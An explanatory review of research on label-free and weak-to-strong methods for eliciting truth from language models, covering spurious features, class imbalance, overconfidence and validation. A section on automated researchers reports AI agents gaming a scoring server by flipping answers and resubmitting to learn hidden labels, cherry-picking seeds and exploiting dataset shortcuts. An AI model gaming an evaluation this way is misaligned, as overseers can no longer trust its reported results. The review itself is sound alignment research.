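| Ensemble of probes weighted by agreement | Yes | No |
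| Ensemble of principal components weighted by accuracy on the easy task | Yes | Yes |

The easy task was to judge which of two numbers is larger. Adding other easy datasets made little difference in preliminary experiments. For comparison, Canavan and colleagues also tried probes pointing in random directions. They measured two ceilings that use ground truth for the hard task, one with a prompt containing correctly labeled examples and one with a supervised probe.

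The label-free probes had advantages that a real supervisor couldn't provide. The researchers read activations from the layer where CCS worked best on ordinary math problems and chose each probe's sign by its test score. The failures below happened despite these advantages.

### Features that stand out more than truth

The tests used school math problems from GSM8K, each paired with one correct and one incorrect solution. The model had to judge which solution was better. In one version of the data, the prompt included a professor's answer, which matched that of one of the two solutions, chosen at random. In another, one solution had extra exclamation points, question marks and periods. In a third, one solution was written in the past or future tense.

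Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy compared with the unmodified problems when the prompt included the professor's opinion. Most stayed within 5 points with the extra punctuation and within 2 with the changed tense. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is the most salient of the three to the model, so unsupervised methods are more likely to find it instead of the truth. Farquhar and colleagues had already proved that the CCS loss can't rule out such features.

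The professor is right half of the time, so a method that always follows the professor scores 50%. Suppose a method is right on 80% of the unmodified problems and follows the professor on a fraction s of the modified ones. Its accuracy falls by

s × (0.80 − 0.50),

so a loss of 10 points means that it followed the professor on about a third of the problems. It would still score 70%, which a supervisor might easily mistake for modest competence at math.

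The professor's opinion is uncorrelated with the truth, but this does not help the label-free methods. Chen and colleagues' guarantee for uncorrelated spurious features also requires a fairly accurate starting classifier, and these methods have no seed labels to train one.

Cluster normalization, the remedy that Laurito and colleagues proposed, did not noticeably improve CCS or the principal component method on the professor's version of the data, possibly because the distraction took a different form. Laurito and colleagues' prompts added one of two words or one of two verdicts, which can form two distinct clusters. The professor gives a different number for each problem, and the model has to compare it with both solutions to see which one it supports.

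The remaining datasets had naturally occurring competing features. LIAR, a collection of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, labels each statement for both factual correctness and political leaning, and the two were uncorrelated in the test data. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the political labels better than the factual ones. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, the same was true of every method except the ensembles of principal components.

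On comments from news sites, the prompt asked either whether a comment was toxic or whether it was sexually explicit. When it asked about sexual content, every method except self-labeled prompting gave answers that matched the toxicity labels about as well as the correct labels, or better. The ensembles that had avoided the political feature failed here, and self-labeled prompting had failed on the political statements, so a supervisor couldn't have picked the right method for one dataset based on what worked on the other.

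This failure is more serious than ICM's on the poems about the sun, because the prompt here named the concept, while the poem prompt gave no hint of the user's preference. The political result may overstate the problem somewhat, because an 8-billion-parameter model probably doesn't know whether many of the statements are true. But a lack of knowledge alone should have produced answers unrelated to either set of labels, and these answers followed politics.

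### Why probes prefer large features

Probes can rely on the wrong feature even when they train on labels. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the usual penalty on large weights. Suppose the diagnosis shifts an X-ray's activations by 1 in one direction and the make of the scanner shifts them by 5 in another. Suppose also that every labeled pneumonia film came from the same make of scanner. To push each film's score 1 unit to the correct side, a probe needs a weight of 1 on the diagnosis or only 0.2 on the scanner. The penalty grows with the square of the weight, so it is 1 for the diagnosis and 0.04 for the scanner, and the probe will rely mostly on the scanner.

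More generally, if λₖ is the variance of the activations along direction k, and vₖ is the weight that the probe gives to that direction after rescaling it to a variance of 1, the penalty is

Σ vₖ² / λₖ.

Directions with high variance are therefore easier for the probe to use. Whitening removes this advantage by transforming the activations so that all directions are uncorrelated and have the same variance. Holstege and colleagues simulated data in which a spurious feature matched the label 90% of the time during training and was five times as large as the real one. After whitening, the probe was almost perfectly accurate on data where the spurious feature was unrelated to the label, as long as the training examples outnumbered the irrelevant features.

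Whitening requires no labels and no knowledge of the spurious feature, but Holstege and colleagues tested it on probes that train on labels, and those labels still show which direction matters. Label-free probes use variance to choose a direction, so if whitening gave every direction the same variance, the principal component method would have no basis for ranking them. Canavan and colleagues tried a related change to their ensembles, rescaling the probes so that all their scores had the same variance. Accuracy got worse on the problems with the professor's opinion.

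### When almost every example is safe

People often want to detect rare behavior, such as an AI system running malicious code. Most of the available examples will then be harmless, and nobody will know exactly how many are harmful.

Unbalanced classes are a problem for CCS because subtracting the averages weakens the truth direction. When 90% of the answers are "Yes", the variance along this direction is 36% of what it would be with balanced classes, and at 99% it is only about 4%. At 100%, every text moves to 0 and the direction disappears from the training data.

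Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct math solutions in the training set from 0% to 100%. With only correct solutions, CCS and the principal component method did much worse than with balanced data, as this argument predicts. With only incorrect solutions, they did about as well as with balanced data, or better. The argument predicts the same failure here too, and the researchers call this result surprising but don't explain it.

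Incorrect solutions may differ more from one another than correct ones do. Some contain an absurd step and others a small slip, so the model may represent some as more clearly false than others. If their positions along the truth direction ran from −0.4 to −1.6 instead of all lying at −1, subtracting the average would leave them spread from −0.6 to 0.6, and a probe could find the direction from that spread. Nobody has tested this explanation. In any case, a supervisor couldn't rely on the effect without knowing that almost all the solutions in the training set were wrong.

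The commands came from an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o mini carried out system administration tasks. In some runs it tried to do the task honestly, and in others it also tried to download and run a harmless stand-in for malware. Canavan and colleagues kept 3,438 sequences of ten commands from 157 tasks, about two-thirds of them safe. They then built training sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe, and tested how well each method ranked safe sequences above malicious ones.

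When 99% or 100% of the examples were safe, no method that used the training set had an ROC AUC above 0.75. The easy-trained probe reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model. It trained only on comparisons of numbers, so the mix of commands couldn't affect it. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the same probe scored 0.67, although other methods, including CCS, could reach 0.75 when the commands were balanced. Nothing about the easy task would have revealed this difference between the models.

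Even with balanced data, the label-free methods did poorly on the commands. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary on Anthropic's research blog, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) attribute this to salient features such as text length. Safe and malicious sequences were about equally long, so a method that sorts them by length learns nothing about safety.

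The dataset also contains a clue that could inflate scores. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and none in the malicious ones. A detector that recognized only the weaker model's style would have an ROC AUC of

0.58 + 0.42/2 = 0.79.

That is higher than most methods scored, so they were not making full use of this clue. The clue may have contributed to the easy-trained probe's 0.87 but can't fully account for it.

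A detector with an ROC AUC of 0.87 can also produce mostly false alarms when malicious sequences are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sequences are malicious, and the scores of safe and malicious sequences follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that catches half of the malicious sequences would also flag about 550 safe ones, so only about one in twelve flagged sequences would be malicious.

Canavan and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, labeling the training set roughly, for example by zero-shot prompting, and then resampling it to contain equal numbers from each predicted class. The same arithmetic weakens this remedy. If the rough labels were as good as this detector, about 8% of the "malicious" half and 0.5% of the "safe" half would really be malicious, so the rebalanced set would still be about 96% safe. The half-and-half threshold in the confidence loss would have the same problem.

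Imbalance does much less harm when a few trusted labels are available. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compared supervised probes trained on a balanced set with probes also trained on many extra negative examples. With 1 to 10 positive examples, the extra negatives raised the average AUC of the five best probes by 0.045 on a set of spam emails and by 0.055 on MASK, a test of honesty. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gains were only 0.000 and 0.007. But on text-message spam, which the probes hadn't trained on, the extra negatives slightly lowered recall, the share of spam caught.

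A lopsided training set can even help when labels mark the rare class. Without labels, a method has to discover that the rare class exists, and a training set of only safe examples contains no trace of it.

### Questions without a right answer

Semi-supervised methods push undecided predictions toward confident ones, as the confidence term in the CCS loss does. But a probability of 0.5 is the most sensible answer to a question of values, or to a research question beyond the model's knowledge.

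To test for overconfidence, Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to GSM8K problems with political claims. They used GPT-4o mini to rewrite the claims as answers to questions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms, and to keep only those that no one could mark as objectively right or wrong. A good method would give correct math solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores, and political claims scores in between.

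They measured this in two ways. The ROC AUC on the math problems shows whether a method can tell right from wrong. Relative confidence shows how much of the spread in scores comes from the math problems. If G is the set of scores on math and P the set of scores on politics, with averages μ_G and μ_P, it is

½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²].

The table works out three invented cases.

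| Behavior of the method | Var(G) | Var(P) | μ_G − μ_P | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident on math, undecided on politics | 1 | 0.04 | 0 | 96% |
| Equally confident on both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Separates math from politics | 0.09 | 0.09 | 2 | 4% |

Some methods had an ROC AUC above 0.8 on the math problems, but the relative confidence of every label-free and easy-to-hard method was below 60%. If the average scores for math and political claims are equal, a relative confidence of 60% means the scores for political claims are spread about 82% as widely as those for math. Someone reading the scores couldn't tell which answers the model had good grounds for.

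The methods failed in different ways. CCS learned to separate math from politics, a very salient division of the mixed data. Self-labeled prompting did well on math but treated the political claims as ordinary factual questions, and after several rounds it marked the politically liberal answers as correct. This resembles confirmation bias, except that the label-writing model was reinforcing a leaning rather than a mistake. An ensemble of principal components weighted by the easy task ranked the math solutions less well than the best methods did.

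The supervised ceiling did much better. It was trained with a target of 0.5 for political claims, and its scores separated right from wrong answers on math and stayed near the middle on politics. The activations therefore contained the information that the other methods missed, but extracting it required labels marking which questions have no answer.

A supervisor could train a separate uncertainty probe on easy questions and apply it to hard ones, but that probe may also transfer poorly. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that linear uncertainty probes can be substantially less reliable than other kinds when the data change, depending on how they were trained.

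Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that their mixture is unrealistic. Math solutions and political opinions look so different that a method can easily sort them by source, and this sorting caused some of the worst scores. A real set of research questions would probably mix answerable and unanswerable ones that look alike. That would make it harder to sort them by source, but also harder to notice which answers deserve little confidence.

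### Combining easy labels with unlabeled hard examples

Labels on easy examples and unlabeled hard examples seem to complement each other. The unlabeled examples show which concepts are salient on the hard task, and the easy labels could rule out the concepts unrelated to truth. Canavan and colleagues therefore trained a probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss and a supervised loss.

It sometimes beat the other methods but was not reliable. A likely reason is that easy labels say nothing about a feature that the easy data don't contain. Suppose a probe's score is

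a × truth + b × professor's opinion.

The comparisons of numbers don't mention a professor, so the supervised loss is the same for every value of b. On the hard problems, the CCS loss is lower for confident, opposite answers, and raising b makes the answers more confident. Once b × opinion outweighs a × truth, the probe gives the professor's answer on the hard problems and still gets every easy question right.

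Adding easy examples in which the professor is sometimes wrong would fix this case. But the supervisor would first have to suspect that the professor's opinion was the distraction. If people couldn't detect the distracting feature, they wouldn't know which examples to add.

The ensembles rest on a different assumption, that the truth is among the salient features even if it isn't the most salient one. Canavan and colleagues combined 128 or 256 probes, either random directions or the leading principal components. In the version without labels, they added probes one at a time, reversing a probe's sign unless it agreed with the current ensemble on more than half of the training examples. This keeps the probes from canceling one another out, but it also reinforces whatever most of them have in common. If that is the professor's opinion, the ensemble will track it more strongly than any single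 probe.

The other version uses the easy labels to weight the probes. Each probe's weight is proportional to

exp((AUC on the easy task − 0.5) / 0.1).

If one of 128 probes has an AUC of 0.9 and the rest are at 0.5, the good probe gets about 55 times the weight of any other, but only 30% of the total. The rest goes to probes that do no better than chance on the easy task, and a few of these could outweigh the good probe if they have large scores on the hard task. The weighting is also limited by the choice of easy task, because a direction that tracks truth about numbers may not do so for politics.

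Ensembles of principal components were the only methods to favor factual correctness over political leaning when prompted to, so the idea has some merit. But they failed on the news comments, and no ensemble or combination did well on all three kinds of test.

### What the study did not test

Canavan and colleagues tested only prompts and probes, with no fine-tuning or weak-to-strong losses, though they note that these losses reward confidence in much the same way as the methods that failed. A weak supervisor's labels might still help, since they carry some information about which concept the supervisor wants, but they might also be wrong in exactly the cases where a salient feature misleads people.

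ICM wasn't in the comparison either, because self-labeled prompting gives labels of similar accuracy with much less compute. Shrivastava and colleagues had tested a probe based on ICM's idea of mutual predictability on ordinary datasets, where it did about as well as CCS. They concluded that, for probes, mutual predictability is another way of favoring directions that separate the data widely. Such a probe would probably also favor salient features, but that result doesn't show how ICM itself would do on the harder datasets.

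Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied weak-to-strong training with misleading features when a minority group is underrepresented in the supervisor's labeled data, the student's unlabeled data, or both. After ordinary weak-to-strong training, they retrained the student on the examples where it was most confident. This needed no group labels, and they report consistent and substantial improvements on several benchmarks. However, the remedy depends on the student being confident for the right reasons, and in Canavan and colleagues' tests, label-free methods and methods trained on easy examples were often just as confident about political opinions as about arithmetic.

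## Tuning and checking a method without trusted labels

Canavan and colleagues could show where each method failed because they had correct labels for their test data. A supervisor of a superhuman model would run the same methods without such labels. Besides naming the concept and locating its boundary, trusted labels therefore guide the choice of settings, stopping point and method.

### Validation labels in classical experiments

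Researchers usually simulate a shortage of labels by discarding most of the training labels from a fully labeled dataset. Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, pointed out that many papers kept every label in the validation set, the separate examples on which researchers compare settings. On a standard benchmark of photographed house numbers, developers would train a method on 1,000 labels and tune it on about 7,300, whereas anyone who really had 8,300 labels would train on most of them.

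Many papers had also tuned the supervised baseline too little. One reported that a form of consistency training with unlabeled images cut the error rate from 34.85% to 12.36% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Oliver and colleagues gave this method and its supervised baseline 1,000 tuning trials each, and the method cut the error rate only from 20.26% to 16.37%. They used a different network, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gain shrank mainly because the baseline was better.

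The table gives their error rates on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 training labels.

| Training method | Uses unlabeled images | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | No | 20.26% |
| Confident pseudo-labels | Yes | 17.78% |
| Consistency training, as above | Yes | 16.37% |
| Consistency training on worst-case alterations, plus entropy minimization | Yes | 13.13% |
| Supervised, with a large and heavily regularized network | No | 13.4% |
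| Supervised, after pretraining on labeled ImageNet photographs | No | 12.09% |

A different network trained without unlabeled images nearly matched the best semi-supervised method, and pretraining on other labeled photographs beat that method. Finding the first network took extensive experimentation, which also depends on validation labels.

In another experiment, a network had to tell six kinds of animal apart, while the unlabeled images came from four categories, some of which weren't among the six. When enough of the categories didn't match, semi-supervised training did worse than training on the labeled images alone. Retuning might have narrowed the gap.

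A realistic validation set is often too small to help. If a method's error rate on n validation examples is an average of independent results, the chance that it lies within p of the true rate is more than

1 − 2 exp(−2np²).

By this formula, it takes about 18,400 examples to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Many of the methods in the study differed by a point or less. Oliver and colleagues also tried validation sets a tenth the size of the labeled training set, or 100 examples for the house numbers. With these sets, they couldn't reliably rank the methods, even when they compared them on the same examples.

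Research on domain adaptation, where labeled and unlabeled data come from different distributions, had the same problem. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021) examined published code and found that most of it used an "oracle", choosing the final model by its accuracy on the target labels that the method is supposed to do without. Under this rule, the newest algorithms beat older ones by more than 20 points. The paper argues that how researchers choose a model may matter more than which algorithm they use.

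### Where weak-to-strong results depend on ground truth

Burns and colleagues got better students by stopping training when the student scored best on ground truth than by stopping when it scored best on held-out weak labels. The measured gain may be slightly too high, because the best of several noisy measurements tends to be an overestimate.

Weak labels are a poor guide for choosing when to stop training, because a student's agreement with them keeps rising while it learns the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of two-choice questions. Early in training, the student agrees with 95% of the supervisor's right answers and 45% of its wrong ones, so it is 83% accurate and agrees with the supervisor on 80% of questions. Later, it agrees with 97% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones, so its accuracy falls to 77% while its agreement rises to 89%. Choosing the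 version that agrees most with the weak labels would therefore select the less accurate one.

The confidence loss reduced this problem. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, stopping on ground truth instead of weak labels added about 15 points of PGR with plain training but only about 5 with the confidence loss. But the loss has its own settings that need tuning.

Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they checked their methods against ground truth many times during development. Their final tests on a held-out model and held-out tasks make it more credible that the confidence loss works on other language tasks, but don't help anyone choose between methods. The confidence loss was best for language tasks, the chain of intermediate models for chess, and generative fine-tuning for reward modeling. Someone with a new kind of task would need ground truth to know which of the three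 to use.

Label-free methods also depend on labels, since researchers have used correct answers to set a probe's sign and choose its layer. In several label-free training runs, performance also peaked and then declined. Shrivastava and colleagues considered it unfair to report only the peak, especially a brief one.

### AI agents that optimized the score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents search for weak-to-strong methods in parallel. Each agent started from a different broad research direction, ran its own experiments and shared its findings with the others. Two human researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 in seven days using a pair of small Qwen models. With the same models, the agents reached 0.97 after five days, 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000.

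The agents were optimizing PGR on a test set of chat preferences. They couldn't see its labels, but they could send predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked and get the PGR back. Wen and colleagues recognize that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set.

Some agents exploited the server directly. An agent could submit its predictions, reverse one and resubmit, and a higher score meant the reversed answer was right. Agents used this method to find the labels of the five examples they were least sure about. In an extreme case, an agent trained the same model with many random seeds, kept the best-scoring one and used it to train the next generation.

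Choosing the best-scoring seed can inflate a score. Suppose 100 runs all have a true accuracy of 70% and the test has 1,000 questions. If their errors are independent, the best run will score about 73.6% on average. If the strong ceiling is 10 points above the supervisor, those extra 3.6 points add 36 points of PGR without any real improvement. Runs that differ only in their seeds make many of the same errors, so the real inflation would be smaller.

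Agents also found shortcuts in two other datasets, one on math and one on code. In the math data, the most frequent answer to a problem was often right. In the code data, agents grouped the solutions by the model that wrote them and found that some groups were correct more often. They also ran the code to see whether it worked. The researchers had tried to remove exploitable patterns from the data, but they had predicted none of these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten per several hundred hours of work. The harder test sets didn't expose the dataset shortcuts, because the same patterns held there.

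For this reason, Wen and colleagues used chat preferences for the main search and kept math and code to check whether the discoveries transferred. They retuned two methods from the chat experiments but changed nothing else. The best one worked on both math and code. The other worked on math but failed on code, where the strong model's answers before training, which the method relies on, were much worse. Because both methods were retuned, this test doesn't show that either would work with settings fixed in advance.

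The researchers also tried one of the agents' better methods, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. They attribute the small gain to the untrained model's weak preferences between pairs of answers, and suspect that a better way of eliciting those preferences would help. The result still fits their wider finding that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the data and models the agents used to develop them.

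### Practice tasks with withheld answers

Without validation labels, developers can build a method on tasks where people know the correct answers but withhold them from the method, then apply it unchanged to the real task. Most experiments on supervising superhuman models have this form. They can show that a method fails outside the task it was built on, as the code result did, provided that nobody has tuned against the final set of answers.

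It can't show that the real task resembles the practice tasks, which must be ones people can grade. Burns and colleagues propose several ways to narrow this gap. They recommend listing every assumption that might fail for a superhuman model and changing each one to see whether the results hold. They also suggest having third graders supervise today's strongest models and checking whether the results resemble those from small-model supervisors. That would test whether human mistakes affect the strong models differently from a small model's mistakes, but a third grader's mistakes may not resemble those an expert makes at the limits of human knowledge.

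### Small samples of expert labels

Experts could instead spend a long time labeling a few examples of the real task. *Tune it the Right Way* (2021) suggests that using a small set of target labels may be reasonable when a domain adaptation method has high best-case accuracy but can't be tuned with any label-free measure.

A small sample is enough to detect a large drop in accuracy. Shafayat and colleagues could tell when to stop training on majority votes with about 170 labeled problems, because accuracy fell so far in the collapse. Choosing between two good methods is harder. Suppose they are 80% and 76% accurate on two-choice questions and disagree on 20% of them. With 100 randomly chosen labels, the better method scores higher a little under 80% of the time. If experts instead label 100 of the questions on which the methods disagree, it scores higher about 97% of the time. Labeling only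 the disagreements doesn't show how accurate either method is, since both may make the same mistakes on the other questions.

A small set of expert labels can easily miss rare failures. If a method makes a dangerous mistake on 1% of inputs, a random sample of 100 inputs has a 37% chance of including none of those cases. If experts skip the questions they can't settle, the remaining sample covers only the easier ones. Expert labels also can't reveal mistakes that the experts make themselves.

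### Deliberately hard test sets

Canavan and colleagues recommend testing label-free methods on data with the difficulties people expect in real use, as they did with misleading and unbalanced datasets. Such tests can rule out methods that look good on ordinary benchmarks. Passing them is weaker evidence than failing them, because real tasks may have problems that nobody foresaw, and Canavan and colleagues warn that this applies to their own datasets too. The agents' tricks show how easily even careful test designers can miss a problem.

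A commenter on Shrivastava and colleagues' post worried that developers would add just enough training data to pass each new test and then deploy the result. Someone replied that a method that solved 90% of the problem across reasonable stress tests, including new ones from other people, would be worth using where a 90% solution helps. Tests by outsiders are a useful safeguard because developers can't tune against them in advance, but outsiders still have to think of the right difficulty.

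### Estimates of error from agreement

Two models that give different answers to a two-choice question can't both be right. If they disagree on 20% of questions, their error rates must add up to at least 20%. A supervisor can measure disagreement without any labels, and so can find a minimum for the models' combined error rate.

Agreement sets no maximum unless the models make independent mistakes. If two models each have an error rate e and their mistakes are independent, they disagree on a fraction

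d = 2e(1 − e)

of questions, so a disagreement of 18% implies an error rate of 10% if both do better than chance. Now suppose the two models also share a misunderstanding that makes both wrong on a tenth of the questions, and make independent 10% errors on the rest. They disagree on 16.2% of questions, so the formula gives an error rate of about 9%, but the true rate is 19%. The shared mistake doubles the error and makes the estimate look slightly better.

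Measures based on one model's predictions can be misleading in a similar way. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) notes that label-free scores may correlate poorly with real accuracy. For instance, low entropy on unlabeled data is supposed to mean that the decision boundary avoids dense regions. But when Oliver and colleagues used entropy minimization to train a small network on two crescent-shaped clusters, the network became extremely confident at every point even though its boundary cut through the clusters.

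One of the agents' best methods, with a PGR of 0.93, repeatedly adjusted the student to raise a label-free score. The score is higher when a model is confident about which of two responses is better and keeps its choice when their order is reversed. A perfect judge would get the highest possible score, but so would a model that always prefers the longer response. The score worked well on the chat data, but confirming that required ground truth.

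### Failures that nobody notices

Some failures are visible without labels, such as a model that starts answering "1" to every math problem. Failures are harder to notice when a method has learned politics instead of factual correctness, or radiologists' opinions instead of the diagnosis, because its answers are still varied, confident and consistent. The answers will also look right to anyone checking them who holds the same mistaken belief.

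Canavan and colleagues give the example of a method for detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. If the method reports no violations, people can't tell whether there were none or it missed them. Its flaws may go unnoticed until they cause a catastrophe.

A classifier that passes every check may still fail as a reward model. Validation measures accuracy on ordinary examples, but training another model against the classifier pushes that model toward outputs the classifier rates too highly. Burns and colleagues list this as an open question for weak-to-strong training. Their reward modeling experiments measured how well students predicted people's preferences but didn't train another model against those students.
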